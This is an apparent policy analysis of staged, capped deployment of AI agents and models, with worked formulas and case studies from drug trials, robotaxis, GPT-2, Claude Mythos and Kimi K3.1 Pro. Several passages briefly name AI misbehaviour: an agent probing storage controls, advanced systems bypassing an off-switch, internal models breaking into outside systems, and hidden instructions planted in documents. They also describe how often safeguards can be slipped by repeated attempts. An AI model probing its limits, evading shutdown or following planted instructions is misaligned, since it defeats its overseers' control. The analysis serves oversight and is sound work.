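California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of such a risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes no numerical likelihood. New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition. Anterola and colleagues also point out that under SB 53 the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a common standard, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

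Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would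 not start for 18 months.

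## Setting a limit on scale and deciding when to raise it

An organisation can adopt a new system while its risk is uncertain by setting a limit on scale, which is a cap on the system's users, uses, permissions or settings. It can then raise the cap as evidence accumulates. The accounting firm has approved its agent to delete ordinary files over 200,000 tasks a year because the mean estimate was below the threshold. But at the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, the agent would make 60 wrong deletions a year. If the firm starts with fewer tasks, it can find out whether the rate is that high while few files are at risk.

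### What an organisation can limit

| Limit on | Example | Harm it mainly reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only six trained employees can give the agent tasks | Misuse, and mistakes by people who do not know its faults | Errors on ordinary instructions |
| Tasks | At most 10,000 tasks in the next stage | Frequent, separate errors | A disaster that a single task can cause |
| Permissions | The agent cannot delete archives or make payments | Large losses, and some harm pathways altogether | Harm through the remaining permissions |
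| Settings | The agent works only for clients with simple accounts | Failures in conditions nobody has tested | Failures in tested conditions |
| Speed | At most 100 tasks a day | Harm done before anyone notices a fault | Harm that takes months to appear |
| Training scale | The supplier at most triples its computing power before testing again | Sudden, unexpected abilities | Abilities that come from better methods or tools |

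Limits on permissions are often the most effective, because they can make a harm impossible rather than just less frequent. Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the information, communication channels and actions it needs, and everything else is off by default. They also suggest giving a system no more capability than its job requires. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the same Berkeley centre has since issued a separate profile for AI agents, on the grounds that methods designed for models do not adequately cover systems that make decisions on their own.

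Limits on users matter most when the risk is misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that companies' capability thresholds and governments' compute thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve, but specify little about who may then get access to a dangerous ability. It proposes using the same tests to sort users into tiers of access. This would not help with the firm's wrong deletions, because trusted employees can trigger them as easily as anyone else.

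Limiting the settings in which a system is used keeps it where the evidence about it applies. For driverless cars, *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes choosing each new test environment based on all the earlier results, and taking more risk as the estimates become more accurate. It acknowledges that developers might stop testing too early or generalise too far from their results.

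A limit on speed controls how much harm a fault can do before someone stops it:

harm before stopping = tasks per day × days to notice and stop × share of tasks that go wrong.

At its planned volume, the firm's agent would do about 800 tasks each working day. If a faulty update made it delete the wrong file in half of them, and staff took five days to notice, the firm would have to restore 2,000 files. With a cap of 100 tasks a day, it would have to restore 250.

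### Scaling up training and release in steps

Developers can apply the same approach before anyone uses a model. For the most advanced models, Barrett, Newman and colleagues propose that developers increase training compute by no more than a factor of three before testing again. A tenfold increase would therefore take three steps. Testers might then discover an ability when it has only partly emerged and the developer can still respond effectively. In their earlier guidance, Barrett and colleagues also asked for especially thorough testing whenever a developer at least doubles the training data or the number of parameters.

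They do not explain why the factor should be three, although it is within the range of the fine-tuning forecasts. Better methods and tools can also improve a model, so a developer could stay within the limit and still produce a model much more capable than the last one it tested. The developer should therefore also test again after any major change in method.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend releasing models in gradual phases, through structured access, or both. With structured access, users send requests to a model on the developer's servers instead of receiving a copy, so the developer can watch for misuse, enforce rules and withdraw the model. Before publishing the weights of a model near or beyond the frontier, a developer should complete a closed stage in which no substantial harm emerges "over a sufficient time period". The most capable models should have the longest evaluations.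 Barrett, Newman and colleagues let developers decide how long is sufficient and how many people should have access in the meantime.

### Calculating the cap

An upper bound on the rate of harm provides a way to choose the size of each stage. Let L be the number of harmful events that an organisation can tolerate, on average, in the next stage, and let u be the upper bound on the rate per task. The stage may then contain at most

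cap = L / u

tasks. If the true rate is no higher than u, the expected number of events is no higher than L. The actual number may still be higher by chance. When the expected number is three, for example, there is a 3% chance of more than six.

Before the first live stage, the firm fixes the agent's known fault with duplicate file names. Because the fix changes the agent, the firm repeats its test of 10,000 tasks. It again sees no wrong deletions, so the upper bound is still 3 in 10,000. Staff can restore a file for $200, so the firm decides to tolerate three wrong deletions per stage. It therefore caps the first live stage at 3 / (3/10,000) = 10,000 tasks.

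If nothing goes wrong in that stage, the firm will have completed 20,000 tasks without a failure. The upper bound will then be half the original, and the cap will be twice the original. Each stage completed without a failure doubles the size of the next one.

| Live stage | Clean tasks beforehand | Upper bound per 10,000 tasks | Cap on the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.5 | 20,000 |
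| 3 | 40,000 | 0.75 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 320,000 | 0.094 | 320,000 |
| 8 | 1,280,000 | 0.023 | 1,280,000 |

By the sixth stage, the cap is higher than the firm's planned annual volume. A supplier with many customers could run more than a million tasks in the eighth stage.

One wrong deletion in the first stage would raise the numerator of the bound from 3 to 4.74. The next cap would then be 3 × 20,000 / 4.74, or about 12,700 tasks instead of 20,000, so the firm could still expand, but much more slowly.

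For graver harms, the limit starts much lower and rises much more slowly. If the firm could tolerate only 0.01 expected events in a stage (L = 0.01), its first stage would contain 33 tasks. Each stage without an event multiplies the total experience by 1 + L/3, so doubling it would take about 208 stages, or more than 17 years with monthly reviews. The partners' threshold for archives, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss per year, is stricter still. If one wrong deletion in five is permanent, that threshold allows 16 tasks a year. Trial use alone cannot justify expansion in such a case.

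The firm also has to decide whether its tolerance resets at each stage. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a rule developed at Uber that applies one tolerance across all stages. A developer sets a tolerable loss for a new feature, such as trips lost from 1,000 users, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%. The software calculates how many users could have the feature within that limit, then subtracts those who already have it. If the accounting firm counted all its live tasks against a single tolerance of three deletions, each clean stage would allow another 10,000 tasks and the stages would never grow.

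A firm can reasonably set a fresh tolerance for each stage if it can verify that the earlier stages did no harm, because it has then used up none of the old tolerance. A single tolerance across all stages is safer if harm could be hidden or delayed. It is also the right choice when one event would be a disaster, since 208 stages at 0.01 expected events each add up to about two expected events.

Zhao, Liu and Deb compared their risk-based rule with fixed timetables, using real data with an artificial deterioration of about 5% added. A fast timetable exceeded the tolerated loss in 22% of trials, while the risk-based rule exceeded it in 12%, close to its 10% target. A slower timetable also exceeded it in 12%, but took 58 hours on average to detect the fault, compared with 44 for the risk-based rule. These results show that setting stages by calculated risk can be both quick and reasonably safe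 when faults are common enough to detect within days. But the Uber system expands unless it finds a problem. For rare or serious harms, an organisation should expand only when the upper bound permits it.

### Using other evidence to justify larger stages

Sound evidence from outside the trial can support much larger stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a system can run while keeping a chosen probability, such as 95%, of no mishap. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, starting from the assessor's earlier confidence that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap.

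The firm could apply this to the storage system's controls, which are ordinary software that engineers can check. The agent has never got past them in 10,000 tasks.

| Earlier confidence that the agent can never get past the controls | Largest next stage with a 95% chance of no breach |
|---|---|
| 92% | 50,000 tasks |
| 82% | 10,000 tasks |
| 50% | 2,000 tasks |
| 7% | 400 tasks |

The cap formula, which ignores such evidence, gives about 170 tasks for the same level of risk. An assessor who wants a stage far larger than all past use has to rely almost entirely on their initial confidence that the system has no such fault. To be 95% sure of no mishap over 100 times as much use, they would have to start out about 95% sure that the fault was absent. A single breach would also invalidate the argument, because it would prove that the fault exists.

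A growing fleet reaches its permitted amount of use sooner than one of constant size. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a fleet of driverless vehicles can safely do five times as much driving as it already has. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports five more. If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, one clean year supports only about a year and a half more. After five years of such growth, quadrupling production would cut the remaining period from 7.2 years to 4.5. The firm should therefore set its cap as a number of tasks rather than a length of time, and estimate how soon growing use will reach it.

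*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on autonomous vehicles, objects to this way of expanding. It argues that relying on a mishap-free record, or on an argument that the system is "probably perfect", exposes the public to undue risk. It extends the criticism to phased releases of updates. The speaker proposes building instead on the safety case, the whole structured argument that a system is safe enough.

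The objection is strong when an early failure could kill someone who never agreed to take part. Bishop and colleagues themselves give reasons to distrust high initial confidence. For example, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and checking. But developers cannot remove all the uncertainty before deployment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the problem as circular because developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying the car, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deploying it. Koopman and Wagner would base the decision on a combination of validation, careful engineering, feedback from use and safety culture.

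Both sides accept that a clean record is not enough when the potential harm is severe. They differ mainly over whether anyone can reliably quantify the other evidence. The dispute hardly matters for the firm's ordinary files, because the firm could tolerate the harm possible under the cap even if the agent is as bad as the upper bound allows. For archives, the firm should not treat 92% as a measurement unless it has a record of how often such judgements turn out to be right.

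### Correcting for repeated checks

Software companies often use canary tests, in which they give a new version to some users at random and block it if it performs significantly worse than the old one. Engineers want to watch the results continuously, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that this requires sequential statistical tests, which remain valid however often they check.

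The firm's upper bound needs no correction as long as the agent completes every task without a failure, because an agent can reach a later check only by passing the earlier ones. The bound does need correction if the firm is willing to continue after a failure. For example, if the firm checks constantly and will continue after as many as three wrong deletions, an agent whose failure rate is just above the level the firm wants to rule out will appear to be below that level at some point about 11% of the time, rather than 5%.

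The firm can correct for this by dividing the 5% equally among the four outcomes it would accept (zero, one, two or three deletions). This raises the numerator for a run with no deletions from 3 to 4.4 and reduces the first stage from 10,000 tasks to about 6,800. The firm can then check the results as often as it likes.

### Writing the conditions

An organisation should write down its conditions for expanding, holding or withdrawing the system before a stage begins, when nobody has a result to defend. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the measures that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can use to make a risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues say developers should reassess the risk after adding safeguards and, if it is still unacceptable, add more, halt the release or recall the model.

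The firm might write the following conditions for its first live stage of 10,000 tasks. They use the simple bound, without the correction for repeated checks.

| Decision | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | At most one wrong deletion, complete logs and no change to the agent | Allow 20,000 tasks after a clean stage, or 12,700 after one deletion |
| Hold | Two or three wrong deletions, or gaps in the logs | Investigate, and allow at most 9,500 tasks after two deletions or 7,700 after three |
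| Withdraw | Four wrong deletions, one failed restoration, or any attempt to get past the storage controls | Remove the permission to delete and return the work to clerks |

The firm can calculate how well the deletion counts would separate good agents from bad ones before it relies on them.

| True rate of wrong deletion | Chance of expanding | Chance of holding | Chance of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
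| 1 in 200,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| 6 in 10,000 | 2% | 13% | 85% |

An agent with a rate of 3 in 10,000 exceeds the firm's threshold of 2 in 10,000 but would still qualify for expansion one time in five. The firm can accept this because the next stage gives it another chance to catch the problem, and each file costs only $200 to restore. For a more serious harm, the firm would have to set a stricter condition, which would hold back more good agents.

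These conditions work only if the firm can see what the agent does and stop it quickly. The firm should compare complete lists of files every day, restore a sample from the backup every week, and set an alert for every deletion the storage system refuses. A refused deletion harms nobody, but it may show that the agent is testing its limits. If files also go missing for other reasons, the firm can randomly assign similar tasks to the agent and to clerks and compare the results. Uber's system uses a control group in this way. Zhao, Liu and Deb also found that treating repeated observations of the same user as independent produced too many false alarms, so the firm should analyse its results by client as well as by task.

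Someone must also have the authority and the means to stop the system. For developers, Barrett, Newman and colleagues suggest emergency shutdown procedures, including a direct line to the operators of the data centres that run large training jobs. They warn that advanced systems might need special design to keep them from bypassing an off-switch. The firm using the agent should practise withdrawing it. If the firm has already dismissed the clerks who used to do the work, managers will be reluctant to switch the agent off, even when the written conditions require it.

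After any significant update, the firm should return to a smaller stage and repeat its 10,000-task test before letting the updated agent work on live files, unless it can show that the new agent is no worse. Salako and Muhammad describe newer methods that combine evidence from before and after a change, which is useful when there is little experience of the new version.

### Where limits fail

A cap on tasks offers no protection if one task can cause a catastrophe. If an organisation could tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of some harm, an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per task would give a cap of 0.003 tasks, so it could not allow even one. The organisation would have to remove the permission or ability that makes the harm possible, or find other evidence that the harm cannot happen.

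A cap that assumes errors occur separately can allow more harm than intended when failures are correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms using the same agent, one faulty update could destroy all their archives at once, even after years without a loss. If the supplier gives each update to ten firms first, a fault that appears promptly can harm only those ten. For faults that stay hidden until a particular date or until an attacker triggers them, the supplier needs daily limits, a tested off-switch and backups that the agent cannot reach. Keeping some customers on a different model would also prevent one fault from affecting everyone.

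Delayed harm makes a stage look clean when it is not. Suppose the firm doubles the size of its stages every month, but discovers wrong deletions only when clients ask for their files three months later. By the end of the fourth month, when it discovers the first month's mistakes, it will have run 150,000 tasks. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the agent will have wrongly deleted 45 files instead of the three the firm was prepared to tolerate in the first stage. The firm should count a task as clean only after enough time has passed for harm to appear, or find a faster way to detect harm, such as the daily comparison of files. Near misses can also give an early warning, but Bishop and colleagues caution that how they relate to actual accidents is uncertain.

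Small trials can also miss effects that depend on the number of users. Criminals who ignore an agent when 50 firms use it may study it once 50,000 do. If they then hide instructions in ten times as many documents, the agent could misdirect files ten times as often without any change in the agent itself. Agents belonging to different firms may also start to respond to each other's messages. A supplier can simulate some of these effects, and should pool incident reports from all its customers, because each firm may see only one odd event. It should also treat a large increase in users as a new setting and pause to look for new kinds of harm, even if the formula would allow the next doubling.

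A developer that publishes a model's weights, or loses them to theft, can no longer limit the model's scale or, as Barrett, Newman and colleagues point out, shut down systems that other people have built with it. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to assess the model as if use were unlimited and nobody could withdraw it. No upper bound above zero can then satisfy the cap formula, so the decision has to depend on how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. Developers can guard against theft through security, and according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Code requires adequate protection against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life.

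Limits on customers also don't cover use inside the developer. Employees may run a new model for months before its release, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than any customer would have. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems were internal, so a cap on customers would not have prevented the break-ins. Barrett, Newman and colleagues recommend considering risk controls even for models that a developer intends only for research. ALLAI notes that the European Code's decision on whether to proceed covers continued development and use as well as placing a model on the market. A developer should therefore count employees' and customers' tasks towards the same cap, log both in the same way, and give internal agents only the permissions each job requires.

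## What limits on scale have achieved in practice

Regulators and developers limited the scale of risky new technologies long before anyone proposed doing so for AI agents. In the best cases, limited use produced the evidence people needed to decide whether to expand. In others, it mainly gave people more time. In one drug trial, everyone who received the drug became gravely ill.

### The TGN1412 drug trial

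TGN1412 was an antibody meant to stimulate the immune system's T cells through a receptor called CD28. In March 2006, a contractor for its developer, TeGenero, ran the first human trial at a London hospital, giving the drug to six healthy volunteers within minutes of one another. *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, reports that all six had severe reactions because their T cells rapidly released cytokines, the molecules immune cells use to signal to each other.

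Nobody knew how people would respond, so the researchers had limited both the number of volunteers and the dose. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, the dose was 500 times lower than a level that had caused no observed harm in monkeys. But human T cells carry CD28 in a different pattern from monkeys' T cells, so the drug had a different kind of effect on people, not just a stronger one. A 500-fold margin can allow for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but it doesn't protect them from a reaction that monkeys cannot have.

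*TGN1412* points out that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, and that the developers had done too few tests on human cells. The cytokine release was a faint warning of a dangerous mechanism, and it should have counted for more than the monkeys' apparent good health.

In *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation*, the European Medicines Agency announced draft rules for potentially high-risk drugs. It published the guideline in 2007 and has since revised it. Two of the precautions now in use would have made a large difference to the TGN1412 volunteers:

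- **A lower starting dose.** Researchers used to start from the highest dose that seemed harmless in animals and give people a fraction of it. For high-risk drugs, they now start from the lowest dose they expect to have any biological effect in people, and use tests on human tissue to estimate it.
- **One person first.** In "sentinel dosing", one volunteer receives the drug, and the doctors wait before treating anyone else.

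ECRIN, a European organisation that supports clinical trials, also lists gaps between groups of volunteers, a review of the data before each increase in dose, and explicit stopping rules.

Sentinel dosing is a limit on scale in which the first stage contains one person. In a group of six, if a drug harms everyone who takes it, treating one person before the other five reduces the number of people harmed from six to one. If it harms one person in ten, the expected number falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, because the first volunteer will probably be fine and the other five will then take the drug. Sentinel dosing works best against harms that are common and appear quickly.

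Researchers also learn little about rare harms from a small trial. If all six volunteers had stayed well, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe reactions would still have been 39%. *Beyond Body Weight* describes another drug, fialuridine, which caused five deaths in a 1993 trial after studies in several species had shown no sign of the problem. With a drug like that, treating one person first helps only if the doctors wait long enough for the damage to appear.

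### Driverless cars in California

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Regulators can restrict where, when and how fast the cars drive. When the first companies applied, nobody knew how often driverless cars would injure people or obstruct busy city streets.

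Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, went through these stages quickly. In June 2022, the commission let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could go no faster than 30 miles an hour and could not operate in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco's fire department had objected that driverless cars were repeatedly getting in the way of its crews.

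A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 75 days after the vote to expand. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

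The fire department's complaints during the limited stage were evidence of a problem, but the commission expanded the service anyway. A written condition, such as a maximum number of obstructed emergency vehicles per 10,000 trips, would have made the complaints harder to set aside. The dragging was a different kind of failure because it required an unusual sequence of events, which a longer trial at night might never have included. Regulators also depend heavily on honest reporting, and Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators.

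However, one company's failure is weak evidence about the safety of driverless cars in general. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human rate per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
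|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The crash counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying to those counts the exact Poisson calculation that Waymo uses for its crash rates. This calculation treats the human rates as exactly known, so the intervals are slightly too narrow.

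Waymo's gradual expansion has made estimates of its cars' crash rate more precise. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* covers the first 7.14 million miles, in which the cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That rate was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. With 38 times as many miles, the range is far narrower, and the estimated reduction relative to human drivers is about the same.

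These comparisons include adjustments, but the main result does not seem to depend on them. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result, but it has to report its crashes to a federal agency, it publishes the data for others to check, and its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals.

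Waymo's data leave several questions open:

- **Deaths.** Waymo does not report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives an idea of the scale, since it required 275 million miles without a single death.
- **New conditions.** The comparison covers ordinary streets, not motorways, in cities with little or no snow.
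- **New software.** The total combines many versions of the driving system, so it cannot show that the latest update is as safe as the ones before it.

Waymo says that it decides whether a new version is safe enough to release based on a safety case and tests of that version, not on these comparisons. It then uses the crash data to check whether the process worked. This partly answers the dispute over whether a clean record justifies expanding, because evidence from the road can support a safety case without replacing it.

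### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI did not know how people would misuse such a model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the release, mentions fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

OpenAI chose to limit the size of the model it published, releasing a version with 124 million parameters in February and one with 355 million in May. By November, it had also released versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, its staff and outside partners studied the risks and looked for misuse.

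The reasons OpenAI gave for publishing the two largest versions included "minimal evidence of misuse so far", beneficial uses, and what it had learned from its partners. These were reasonable grounds for a decision in 2019, but they did not set an upper bound on the risk. OpenAI could not monitor models running on other people's computers, so it could see only misuse that left public traces. Most of its experience was also with smaller models, which might have been too weak to attract the people who would misuse a larger one.

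The staged release of GPT-2 probably achieved more as a delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The paper proposes giving such stages a clearer purpose by having outsiders audit the model during the release and a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fear that the developer would cut off their access.

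This case doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm, because misuse might have been equally rare if OpenAI had published the full model in February. The staged release limited access only because OpenAI kept the larger versions secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a counterexample from 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

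### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The main unknowns were how large the advance was and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

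AISI tested the model early and reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and considered two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests of exploiting known flaws into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that sceptics who had called the two models equal had relied on results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy to separate the models.

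The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending much more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws mattered.

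On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched two versions of a slightly stronger model. It offered Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

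Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic also said it had extensively tested its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, against simulated attackers. It did not argue that the underlying model was less dangerous than it had feared.

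That is the right kind of evidence for the decision, but the limited release in April could supply little of it. The organisations in Project Glasswing were trusted users with no reason to try to defeat a filter, so their use of the model could show its capabilities but not how well the filter would hold. The restricted period did give Anthropic time to improve its safeguards and defenders time to fix their software.

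The most useful number would have been the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards when someone is trying hard. VKTR reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure doesn't measure how often they miss dangerous requests. If they caught 99% of them, someone who could try 100 independent variations would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic can reduce that chance if it notices repeated attempts and closes the account. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

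The same article noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available yet. Outsiders therefore had to rely mainly on the company's judgement that its safeguards were good enough. No obvious disaster had followed GPT-5.5's release, but this was only weak evidence that a stronger model with different safeguards would be safe.

Kahn (2026) reported that, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The order showed that a government can stop the use of a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. But nationality is a poor predictor of misuse, and the suspension also cut off the defenders Anthropic had chosen to help. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic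 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the model's weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they were available for download the next day. Moonshot could have limited who used the model until it published the weights, after which the only remaining limit was on what the model had learned.

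*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of that limit. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without this material. The test required a model to take control of programs such as the Linux kernel by exploiting recently disclosed flaws. A version trained on all the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

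Few developers have published such a direct measurement of a precaution's effect, and this one shows that the effect was small. If attempts were independent, the two results would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt, and an attacker could make up almost all the difference by trying four times instead of three. In practice, a fourth attempt would help less than that because some tasks are much harder than others. But anyone with the weights can also cheaply train the model further on hacking material.

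Moonshot argued that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had scored higher on the same test, at 85.7%. It did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless, but it argued that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

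Defenders do benefit, but the comparison with closed models leaves out the closed models' safeguards. Attackers cannot make full use of a closed model if its developer blocks their requests and closes their accounts, so they may gain more from a slightly weaker model that they can download and that never refuses.

AISI's tests support this concern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach that level on its new simulated company networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the details:

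| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| A harder version of the same network | 1 complete attack | None, but it came close |
| The most difficult network | None | None |

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is weak evidence that K3.1 Pro is more capable. The 95% intervals for their success rates are 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

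AISI published these results on 8 December, about five weeks after Moonshot had published the weights, so it was too late to stop the release even if the results had justified doing so. TechInformed had reported earlier that British and American government testers saw Kimi K3 complete a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, after they gave it initial access. Under the minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues proposed, even one success on such an attack can call for extra safeguards, which a developer cannot keep in place once it has published the weights.

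It is too early to know how much harm K3.1 Pro will do. Even if attacks increase, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, because Moonshot cannot see what people do with their copies. The release may therefore never produce evidence like that in Waymo's mandatory crash reports.

### Evidence, enforcement and commercial pressure

| Case | Evidence from the limited stage | Who could enforce the limit | Commercial pressure |
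|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | Clear, at the cost of six serious injuries | Drug regulators and the trial's doctors | Treating volunteers together saves time and money |
| Cruise | Warnings that did not prevent expansion | State regulators | General Motors had promised investors rapid growth |
| Waymo | Precise injury rates, but no separate death rate | State regulators | Revenue grows with the number of cars and cities |
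| GPT-2 | Weak signs that misuse was rare | OpenAI, until it published each version | Low, because OpenAI was not selling the model |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Good on the model's abilities, poor on its safeguards | Anthropic and the US government | Rival models and a planned stock market listing |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A measured effect of removing data, but no outside test of the new model's hacking before publication | Moonshot, until it published the weights | Competition with other open and closed models |

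Waymo learned the most because its early service closely resembled the later one. The cars carried paying passengers on public streets, and the company had to report crashes and could compare its record with that of human drivers. GPT-2's limited stage used smaller versions of the model, and Project Glasswing's was restricted to trusted users. These differences from the wider release were the ones that mattered, so good results in the limited stage were much weaker evidence of what would follow. If no plausible result of the limited stage would change an organisation's decision, the limit can only delay the release.

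Delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time. Project Glasswing let some organisations look for flaws before attackers had access to a similar model. Moonshot published its weights about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives a rough idea of how much time the restriction provided. Organisations outside the programme had less chance to benefit because they could not use the restricted model to search their own software.

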